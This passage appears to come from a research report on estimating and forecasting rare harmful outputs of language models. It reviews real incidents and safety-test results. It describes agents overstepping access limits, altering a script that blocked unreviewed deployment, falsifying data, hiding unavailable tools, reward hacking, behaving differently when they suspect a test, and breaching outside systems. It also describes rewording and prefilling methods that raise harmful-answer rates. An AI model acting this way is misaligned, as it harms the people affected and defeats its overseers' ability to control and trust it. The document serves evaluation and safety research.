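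The method is unreliable when the altered model rarely writes some of the harmful answers that the original model would give. Suppose the original model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a harmful answer, split equally between two kinds. The altered model writes the first kind 30% of the time and the second once in 100,000 samples. A run of 500 samples would almost always miss the second kind and give an estimate of half the true risk. About one run in 200 would include it, and that single sample, with a weight of 5, would make the estimate around 100 times too high. The average over many runs is still correct, but a researcher who does one run would probably see a stable estimate that is too low.

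For most requests, estimates from 1,000 weighted samples agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. Angell and colleagues also estimated how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B flatter users or invent facts, using 20 leading questions for each behaviour. One question asked about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and it helped most with flattery, the rarer behaviour.

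These comparisons cannot confirm very small estimates. Ten thousand direct samples can't give a figure between zero and 1 in 10,000, and a single harmful answer among them is compatible with a true risk anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The researchers left out requests with no harmful direct samples. For one request to Phi-4, their method estimated a risk of 5 in a trillion. That may be right, but 10,000 direct samples would almost certainly have contained no harmful answers even if the risk were one in a million.

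A newer method, described in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), samples only from the original model, not an altered one. It pauses partway through the answers and continues more copies of those that look likely to turn harmful. Suppose 100 partial answers each carry a weight of 1%, and 98 of them begin as refusals and two begin to comply. The program redraws the set so that each group has 50 copies. Each refusal now carries a weight of 1.96% and each compliant opening 0.04%, so the groups still total 98% and 2%. If five of the 50 compliant copies end in a harmful answer and none of the refusals do, the estimated risk is 5 × 0.04%, or 0.2%.

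Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average no matter how the program groups the answers, although poor grouping makes it less precise. They report that it was more efficient than direct sampling on several safety tasks. Researchers can also rescore the same samples if they later change their definition of harm.

### Checking estimates down to one in a billion

To test an estimator on very rare events, researchers need to know the events' true probability. Counting how often they occur is impractical, because measuring the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to within about 10% would take around 100 billion samples. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead chose artificial events whose probability they could calculate another way.

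Most of their 319 events are the appearance of one particular token somewhere in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. The model writes ordinary text, and at each step the software reads off the probability that the target token v comes next, stopping once the token has appeared:

Σ_t p(v | y₁ … y_{t−1}), summed over the steps before v first appears

The average of this sum over many texts is the probability of the event. If the target token has a probability of 2 in 100 billion at each of 50 steps, the sum is one in a billion, even if the token never appears. There is no such shortcut for harmful advice, because it can take countless forms.

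Their estimator also uses importance sampling. They train the altered model to produce the event more often, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the original. A program adjusts the penalty's strength when the importance weights become too uneven. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, this training needs no examples of the event.

The researchers tested it on GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and on a Gemma 2 model with about 2.6 billion. For 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, they made each estimate from 128 samples after training. Typically, 95% of the estimates fell within a factor of about 15 of the true value. For a one-in-a-billion event, that range is about 1 in 15 billion to 1 in 70 million. This is crude, but it would be enough to tell such an event from a one-in-a-million event.

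For 50-token GPT-2 texts, the method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million to within a factor of ten, compared with 92 million for direct sampling. Even including the training of the altered model, direct sampling took about 950 times as much computation.

The advantage was much smaller for events that required three specific tokens in any order. At best, the method used one-eleventh of the compute that direct sampling needed, and for the most common of these events it used over 100 times as much. These events were less rare, which favours direct sampling, but they were also harder to cover because they can happen in more ways. Errors were also larger on Gemma 2 than on GPT-2.

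Harmful answers would be harder still. In the single-token tests, training could directly raise the probability of the target token. For a complex failure, Yang and colleagues suggest training on something the failure requires. For example, if the failure is an AI agent deleting important data without permission, training could make delete commands more common. Their preliminary experiments suggest that this looser target can work, though with larger errors. Their main tests do not include harmful answers.

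### Rewording a request

People who get a refusal often rephrase the question instead of sending it again. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a model from xAI, write 25 rewordings of each request without trying to disguise its purpose. Grok-3 declined to reword four requests about biological threats, which left 309 requests. The next table gives the estimated risks for two of them, with the riskiest of the 25 rewordings in the last column.

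| Request | Model | Original wording | Riskiest rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to spread xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 9.3 in 10 million | 19% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 in 10 million | 28% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 2 in 10,000 | 45% |
| How to make someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 5 in a trillion | 0.15% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 in 10 million | 0.14% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |

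The wording that brought Llama-3.1-8B to 28% replaced "the best way to spread" with "the leading method to encourage" and "attitudes" with "stances", changes that do not look like an attack.

The exact size of most of these jumps is uncertain because the starting values are too small to confirm by direct sampling. But both figures for Qwen2.5-7B on the xenophobia request are large enough to check this way, and they differ by a factor of more than 2,000. Someone who sent that model the original wording 25 times would have about a 0.5% chance of getting a harmful answer, compared with at least 45% if they tried each of the 25 rewordings once.

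A typical rewording would raise the risk much less than the worst of 25. Picking the highest of 25 estimates also favours those that happen to be too high, so the researchers checked the result by direct sampling. For 100 of the requests, they drew 100 answers to the original and 100 to its riskiest rewording. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Errors in the estimates therefore can't explain the effect. Some rewordings also changed the content slightly, so not every difference comes from wording alone. For example, one request about harming a dog lost its second question.

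To judge how safe a model is on a topic, a developer therefore needs to know how the risk varies across all the ways people might ask about it.

### Forecasting from a small test

ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. Liu and colleagues point out that, at that volume, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million could occur thousands of times a day. If every message carries the same risk, the expected number of harmful answers is the number of messages times the risk. A million messages a day with a risk of one in a million each would produce one harmful answer a day on average, though on 37% of days there would be none.

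The risk of a harmful answer varies widely between requests. Suppose that out of a million requests, 1,000 have a risk of 10% and the rest have a risk of one in a million. The expected number of harmful answers is about 101, and 100 of them come from the 1,000 risky requests. A test of 100 randomly chosen requests would have only about a 10% chance of including even one of these. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* addresses this problem by trying to predict when failures will emerge as use grows. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes that aim from measuring the probability of a single event precisely.

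*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the query risk, q, of each request in a small test. For the ten riskiest requests, it plots −log(−log q) against the logarithm of the share of test requests that are at least as risky. It then fits a straight line to these points and extends it to estimate the query risk at smaller shares, such as the riskiest one in 100,000.

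The invented figures below follow such a line. The logarithms are natural, and each tenfold increase in the number of requests halves −log q.

| Number of requests | −log q for the riskiest | Query risk of the riskiest | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% | measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% | measured |
| 10,000 | 2 | 13.5% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 | 36.8% | forecast |

A developer who tested 1,000 requests and found that none got a harmful answer more than 2% of the time could predict that, among 100,000 requests, at least one would get a harmful answer more than a third of the time.

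The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, these maxima follow one of three families of distributions. The researchers assume that the Gumbel family applies, which gives a straight line in this plot. They support this choice by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, so it is a well-motivated guess that needs testing.

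To test it, they had a model without the usual refusal training write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They then used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024, and their base models.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual highest risk 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. Jones and colleagues report an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, and if 72% of forecasts were off by less than one, the rest must have been off by more than three on average. Underestimating risk is the worse error for safety, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the test requests.

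Most of these forecasts estimate the probability that the model will produce one specific sentence containing dangerous information, rather than any harmful answer. The researchers chose this measure because they could compute it in a single pass through the model, without sampling. But it leaves out every other way of giving the same information, so it underestimates the real risk.

A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to real use. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 requests and counted those containing a keyword that suggested harm, though harmless answers could contain it too. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. When no test request had a risk above 50% but one in the larger set did, the method predicted the higher risk three times out of four.

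Jones and colleagues also studied behaviour that no user was trying to provoke. They wrote roughly 100,000 ordinary system prompts, for assistants in sales, medicine and other fields, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions such as whether it would resist a temporary shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose the undesirable option were off by 5 percentage points on average. A model's multiple-choice answers may not predict what it would do in a real task.

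All these forecasts assume that test requests and later requests come from the same source. This assumption is reasonable for steady everyday traffic, but it fails when people learn which wordings work and share them. Because each forecast uses only ten requests, it also depends heavily on which ones happen to be in the test. The largest extrapolations covered about 1,000 times as many requests as the test, but going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.

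Importance sampling could replace the fixed sentence with real estimates of harm. Angell and colleagues tried this with their 7,725 rewordings. If F(t) is the share of tested requests with a risk of at most t, then the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds t is

1 − F(t)^n

For example, if 1% of the tested requests exceed the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new requests will too. Estimates from a random 30% of the rewordings accurately predicted the highest risks in the other 70%. This was easier than predicting risks for new topics, because rewordings of the same request could fall into both groups.

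### Applying the results to commercial products

Most of the direct measurements of harmful answers in this section come from open models with at most 14 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues' importance sampling requires access to a model's weights, so only the companies that own the largest commercial models could apply it to them.

None of the five models reasoned before answering. In principle, the method extends to reasoning models if the reasoning and the answer are treated as one long text and only the answer is judged. But the weights are harder to control in longer texts. To keep a weight of 1/3000 over 5,000 tokens, the altered model's probabilities could exceed the original's by only about 0.16% per token on average, compared with 8% over 100 tokens. For conversations with several turns, researchers would also have to simulate what the user says next.

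The estimates will also be too low if the judge misses harmful answers, which is most likely when they look innocent. Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned model could produce answers that escape detection.

The test requests also differ from ordinary traffic because all 313 ask for something harmful. If one in 10,000 of a service's 2.5 billion daily messages were such a request, and the average query risk were 1 in 1,000, the service would give 250 harmful answers a day, or one per 10 million messages. Both rates are guesses, and the result changes in proportion to each.

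These experiments tested models without the filters that commercial services often add to check requests and answers. A filter that caught 95% of harmful answers would cut the 250 to about 12, if its mistakes were independent of the model's. A provider could easily notice one account sending the same request 10,000 times, but would have much more trouble noticing 10,000 people who each sent it once.

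## Which failures appear in deployed systems?

Chatbots in public use have flattered users, invented legal citations, posted antisemitic messages and mentioned goblins unusually often. Agents under test have broken into real companies' systems. Developers have traced some of these failures to training and others to a few lines in a system prompt. Such reports prove that a failure happens in practice, but they seldom include the total number of answers, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

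### Counts without a total

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It lists court decisions about filings that contain material fabricated by AI, most often citations of cases that do not exist. It has gained hundreds of entries since he started it in 2025. Each entry is good evidence of a failure in real use, because someone relied on the fabricated material and a court noticed.

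A rising count does not prove that models invent citations more often. Suppose people file 10,000 AI-assisted documents in one year and 40,000 in the next, while the share with an invented citation falls from 1% to 0.5%. The number of faulty filings would double from 100 to 200, even though the rate halved. The count also rises when judges and opposing lawyers check citations more carefully. It leaves out fabrications that lawyers caught before filing and those that nobody caught.

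A court decision rarely establishes why a model invented a case either. The cause could be an old model, a product without web search, or a user's demand for a precedent to support a hopeless argument. Usually only the developer can investigate further, because it alone has the training data, prompts and traffic. Developers also benefit from a reassuring explanation, so their accounts are most convincing when they removed the supposed cause and the failure stopped.

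### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks that user feedback probably increased the sycophancy further, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

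The formula for the optimum of reward training shows how this could happen. Suppose a candid answer and a flattering one are equally probable before training. The main reward gives 1.0 to the candid answer and 0.4 to the flattering one, while user feedback gives them 0.3 and 0.8. If feedback has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the candid answer's combined reward exceeds the flattering one's by 0.6 − 1.1w. With β = 0.1, the flattering answer's share at the optimum is as follows:

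| Weight of user feedback | Candid answer's lead | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 2.2% |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 16.8% |
| 0.6 | −0.06 | 64.6% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a change that seems harmless alone can make flattery much more common when combined with other changes. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.2 increases flattery by only two percentage points, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 increases it by almost 48. Flattery also becomes common before it earns the higher reward.

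Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model's mathematics, coding, chat quality and safety, but none of the tests that informed launch decisions specifically tracked sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of users on the old version. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

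The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which measured much the same approval that the new reward had trained the model to win. The expert testers' impressions did not depend on whether users were pleased, and OpenAI later acknowledged that these impressions were a hint of something important.

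By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, which mitigated much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

Restoring the old version is strong evidence that the update caused the behaviour, but the evidence about which part of the update caused it is weaker. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not describe an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so many probably encountered the behaviour. OpenAI's account does not give the share of answers that were sycophantic before or after the update.

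### Two failures of Grok's prompt

In 2025, system prompt changes caused two failures in Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X.

On 14 May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations for a few hours. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one that began when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the change bypassed the company's review process. In this case, the model was following an instruction about the subject, but in conversations where it made no sense.

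The failure in July was less direct. Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and once called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that late on 7 July, an update to the software around the model accidentally added a set of old instructions to the prompt. They stayed there for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot.

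xAI then looked for the lines responsible by ablation, which means removing parts of a system and checking what changes. It identified three. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending politically correct people. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. The last told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

None of these lines mentions Jews, Hitler or any political position, but in a thread full of hate speech, a reply that matches the tone is also hateful. xAI concluded that the lines made Grok give more weight to earlier posts in the thread than to its own values, and that they reinforced leanings users already had. On a friendly thread, the same lines would probably have produced at worst a chatty answer, which may be why nobody noticed the danger when they were written.

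The ablations make this explanation better supported than most. However, Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted, and a tendency to echo other users does not easily account for those. Three lines about tone could bring out such posts only if the model already gave them some probability. xAI's statement covers what triggered the behaviour but not how the model learned it.

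### Why OpenAI's models talked about goblins

Absurd output can come from sampling an improbable token, but it can also be a habit learned in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of one such habit. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

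The investigators found a clue in "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality whose system prompt asked for playful language and enthusiasm about knowledge. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The prompt explained part of this, and a reward explained more. OpenAI had trained its models to adopt the Nerdy personality with a reward meant to favour that style, but the reward also unintentionally favoured mentions of creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets the investigators checked, it tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words.

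OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit spread to answers without it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if they had gone from 1% to 4% of answers with the prompt, they might have gone from 0.01% to 0.04% without it. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training with one prompt can easily affect its answers to others.

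Later training probably reinforced the habit. Developers often use a model's own answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. It also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4, although the Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5. OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent, to suppress mentions of goblins, and published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

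These figures come from real traffic, which is rare, but they show only relative change. A rise of 175% could take a word from one answer in a million to 2.75 in a million, or from one in a thousand to 2.75 in a thousand. The case does show that rewarding one style can make a strange output more likely on prompts that the reward never covered.

### Failure rates in simulated everyday work

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, comes closest to giving a failure rate for ordinary agent work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its staff had given to Codex. It kept each conversation up to the final turn, then had GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each write a new final turn. Another language model simulated the software tools' responses.

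A language-model monitor graded the results for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means an action that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Severity 4 means an action that seems to belong to a broader misaligned plan.

| Flag from the monitor | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
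| Severity 3 or higher | 0.135% (73 tasks) | 0.063% (34 tasks) |
| Severity 4 | none | none |

Astra received a severe flag in about one of every 1,600 tasks. In one severe case, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret token from a running service and used the token to read Slack messages. In another, a user wanted to deploy code from an unreviewed branch, and Astra altered the script that prohibited this. Milder flags, for faults such as overstating success, were over 200 times as common as severe ones.

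A gap of 73 to 34 is too large to be due to chance. It may still exaggerate the improvement, because the monitor looks for misbehaviour in the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. The monitor may therefore have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour.

Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had written such a remark, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, so awareness that the models put into words is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The simulation was fairly realistic. When a judge compared each of Astra's simulated results with the original, it picked the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time, and 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

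The tasks came from OpenAI's own employees, who write a lot of code and have unusual access to internal systems. The rate for ordinary customers could be higher or lower.

### Tests built to provoke failure

Failure rates are far higher in tests designed to elicit failures. The next table shows some results from the same report. OpenAI ran the first two tests without its products' extra safeguards, while the last row includes the default rules on asking for approval.

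| Behaviour under test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a planted service outside its assignment when its own task is extremely hard | 55.4% | 0% |
| Follows improper instructions found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Causes an unwanted outcome in office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with rules on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |

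Sol's 64% and its 0.135% in simulated everyday work are consistent. The larger figure covers only cases where Sol has met an obstacle of a chosen kind, and most coding tasks never present one. The two figures also use different definitions of failure, since most of the obstacles in the test involved low stakes.

OpenAI reports that Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra in coding tasks chosen to elicit deception. When the researchers disabled a search tool that a task required, Sol was ten times as likely as Astra not to disclose that the tool was unavailable.

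A test built from real conversations can also be a poor measure of the usual failure rate. OpenAI measures unsafe answers on difficult production conversations, chosen because its existing models handled them badly. It measures factual errors on conversations in which users had reported a mistake. OpenAI warns that both results overstate how often its models fail in ordinary use. The Next Web (2026) reports that Astra's hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%, but the rate on any hallucination benchmark depends on the questions.

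These tests can also miss rare failures if they have too few runs. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. Sol had done so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and Astra produced no false labels.

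Apollo put little weight on Astra's low rates because it had only three days to test the model, and at the highest reasoning setting about half of Astra's samples mentioned being evaluated. Models may behave better in situations that look like tests.

The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked external open-source projects, for example by contributing malicious code under a false identity. All of this took place in simulation. When the assignment was worded more clearly to put the internet off limits, Astra attacked such projects in 2 of 500 runs of the same kind of exercise, a rate 30 times lower.

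Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). The institute does not know how much Astra's suspicion that the environment was fake affected its behavior.

### Comparing companies and newer models

Each company designs its own tests, so their reports cannot be used to rank models. The security company Gray Swan runs the same tests on models from many developers. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports Gray Swan's results for reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

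The same developer can do well on another test. Attacks that hide instructions in the material a model reads succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against an Nvidia model. The reward hacking test used only 25 scenarios, so a different selection could erase the gap between 0.8% and 4.1%, though probably not the one between 4.1% and 62.8%.

Attack success rates also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. On another Gray Swan benchmark, which OpenAI cites, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

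Rates do not capture every kind of failure. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, a model that expert teams used for demanding biology projects. The model cited only loosely relevant literature and exaggerated how new its ideas were. Anthropic calls these failures of judgement "subtle yet pervasive", and a monitor that looks for forbidden actions would not flag them. The company rates the model's overall misalignment risk as low, but that rating is an assessment rather than a measured frequency.

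Developers can also withhold a model until it passes certain tests. OpenAI introduced alignment tests that Astra models had to pass before its staff could use them widely as coding agents. The failures seen in public are therefore those that testing missed or that the developer decided to accept.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its safety report, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow over time, and so argues that similar scores mean alignment is falling behind. This suspicion is reasonable, but the scores alone cannot confirm it.

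### Agents that broke into real systems

The most serious incidents of 2026 involved agents that reached real targets during testing. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents coordinated through a hidden message board and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached other organisations' live systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* describes another case in which a model created fake identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code.

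Three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000, may not mean that such failures are rare when the agent has an opportunity, because in most runs it probably had no route to an outside system. If only 30 runs had offered both a working connection and a reason to use it, three incidents would mean a rate of 10% among those runs. The published figure does not include the number of such runs, which matters more than the total.

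Other evidence points to learned behaviour. Anthropic found the same two problems across its incidents: Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described milder forms of both in earlier safety reports. Independent rare accidents would be unlikely to share this pattern.

OpenAI's test with the planted service used the kind of problem its agents were working on when they attacked Hugging Face. Sol attacked the service in 55.4% of those runs, so attacking was a common output of the model under such conditions. The breach is harder to interpret because the agents read one another's messages, so one agent's unusual idea could have spread to hundreds that would not have had it alone.

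OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding work to eagerness to finish the task and a habit of treating anything not expressly forbidden as allowed. Training that rewards finished tasks more reliably than it penalises shortcuts would probably produce both. Astra's training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks, and Astra left the planted service alone in every run. But it carried out attacks in the British exercises, which suggests that the effect of this training did not extend to every situation.

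## Is the suppressed behaviour still in the model, and can it be removed?

The suppressed behaviour is usually still in the model. Safety training makes a model unlikely to begin a harmful answer but leaves much of its ability to write one, and a small amount of further training can bring the behaviour back. Developers can keep some specialised knowledge out of a model by filtering its training text beforehand. Filtering works poorly against falsehood and rudeness, because they appear in every kind of text and a model can produce them without copying them.

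### Where in a reply safety training acts

The probability of a completion is a product of token probabilities, so training can make a harmful answer rare by lowering a single factor. In the extreme case, training lowers the probability of the answer's first token to almost zero and leaves the probabilities of the later tokens unchanged. If that first token appears anyway, the rest of the answer is as likely to follow as it was before training.

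Qi, Panda and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that the safety training of two open model families, Llama 2 and Gemma, came close to this. On harmful answers to 330 requests, the KL divergence between the chat models and their base models was much larger at the first few tokens than later on. The researchers also had the models continue answers to the requests that already began with the opening words of a refusal.

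| Model | Harmful answers, normal start | Harmful answers after "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 68.6% | 2.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 7B, base | 85.4% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 7B, chat | 2.1% | 0% |

Starting the base models' responses with five words of refusal prevented harmful answers almost as well as all the safety training did in the chat models. Base models learn from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues once it has begun, so safety training only has to make the model start one.

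A harmful opening also makes a harmful continuation more likely. When the reply already contained five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama 2 chat model continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and with 40 tokens it did so in 57.0%. This may partly explain why repeating a refused request sometimes works, since a single randomly sampled reply that doesn't open with a refusal can be enough.

### Why the later tokens change less

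Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to gaps in training. People who write example answers do not write refusals that begin halfway through harmful instructions. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always refuses from the first word almost never starts giving harmful instructions, so the reward cannot teach the model to stop partway through.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, argue that training has less effect on later tokens because of their position. Early tokens receive a strong training signal because they affect everything that follows, they say, while the signal for later tokens weakens as it passes through a long context. They looked for tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did, and penalised them during generation. In tests where Llama 3.1 8B's replies already began with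 a few compliant tokens, the rate of harmful replies fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. But most of the penalised tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words, so the experiment doesn't identify which change made the model safer. The method also requires running the base model alongside the chat model. When the researchers built a similar penalty into training, it cut successful attacks on Llama and Qwen models by 48% to 98%.

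Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give a third explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on the correct token's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, the push is 0.98. Once the refusal is under way, the model might give the next word a probability of 0.99, which leaves a push of only 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove that the training signal becomes negligible at late positions if these probabilities approach 1. In the two Llama base models they measured, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off nearer 0.5, so the signal would shrink but not vanish.

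An experiment by Qi and colleagues helps to choose between these accounts. They fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on examples in which a refusal begins after up to 100 tokens of harmful text. This training cut the rate of harmful continuations from 57.0% to 4.5% when the reply already contained 40 harmful tokens. If distance from the start were the main obstacle, the training should have largely failed. The 1 − p rule predicts that it would work, because a refusal in the middle of harmful text is very improbable and so gets a large training update. The result also fits the original explanation that ordinary training data leave such cases out.

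### Holding back harmful text further into a reply

More recent methods try to suppress harmful text at every position. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, measured the effect on each token of an unsafe response as

δ(t) = log p_before(token t) − log p_after(token t)

Here p_before and p_after are the token's probabilities before and after safety training. Zero means no change. With natural logarithms, which are the norm in machine learning, a value of 3.3 means training divided the token's probability by e^3.3, or about 27. Standard DPO averaged 3.3 at positions 20 to 100. The new method averaged 9.0, which corresponds to dividing the probability by about 8,100.

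The method sorts pairs of safe and unsafe answers from easy to hard, by how close the untrained model's own reply is to the safe one. Training then runs in three stages, and after each stage the current model becomes the new reference against which DPO measures change. Updating the reference lets the model move further from its starting point, which probably explains some of the extra suppression. The ordering also seems to matter, because a version that updated the reference but shuffled the examples within each stage did worse.

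The next table shows how often three models continued harmfully when their reply already began with harmful text.

| Model | No safety training | Standard DPO | Staged method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 88.2% | 41.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 88.8% | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 82.0% | 34.2% | 15.3% |

The typical unsafe token became about 300 times less probable than under standard DPO, yet failures fell by only 30% to 61%. Token probability was measured on particular sentences from a test set, and a model can avoid those sentences and still give harmful advice in other words. The 300-fold figure is also an average of logarithms, so a few tokens that became extremely improbable can inflate it.

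The side effects were small in these tests. Scores on two general benchmarks differed from those of standard DPO by about three points at most, and the models almost never refused harmless requests. However, the researchers had to shorten one model's training because its writing got worse. They started from models whose safety training had already been removed. The method added little on the ordinary releases of the same models, which rarely gave harmful answers to begin with. The main experiments also did not test whether the suppression survives further fine-tuning.

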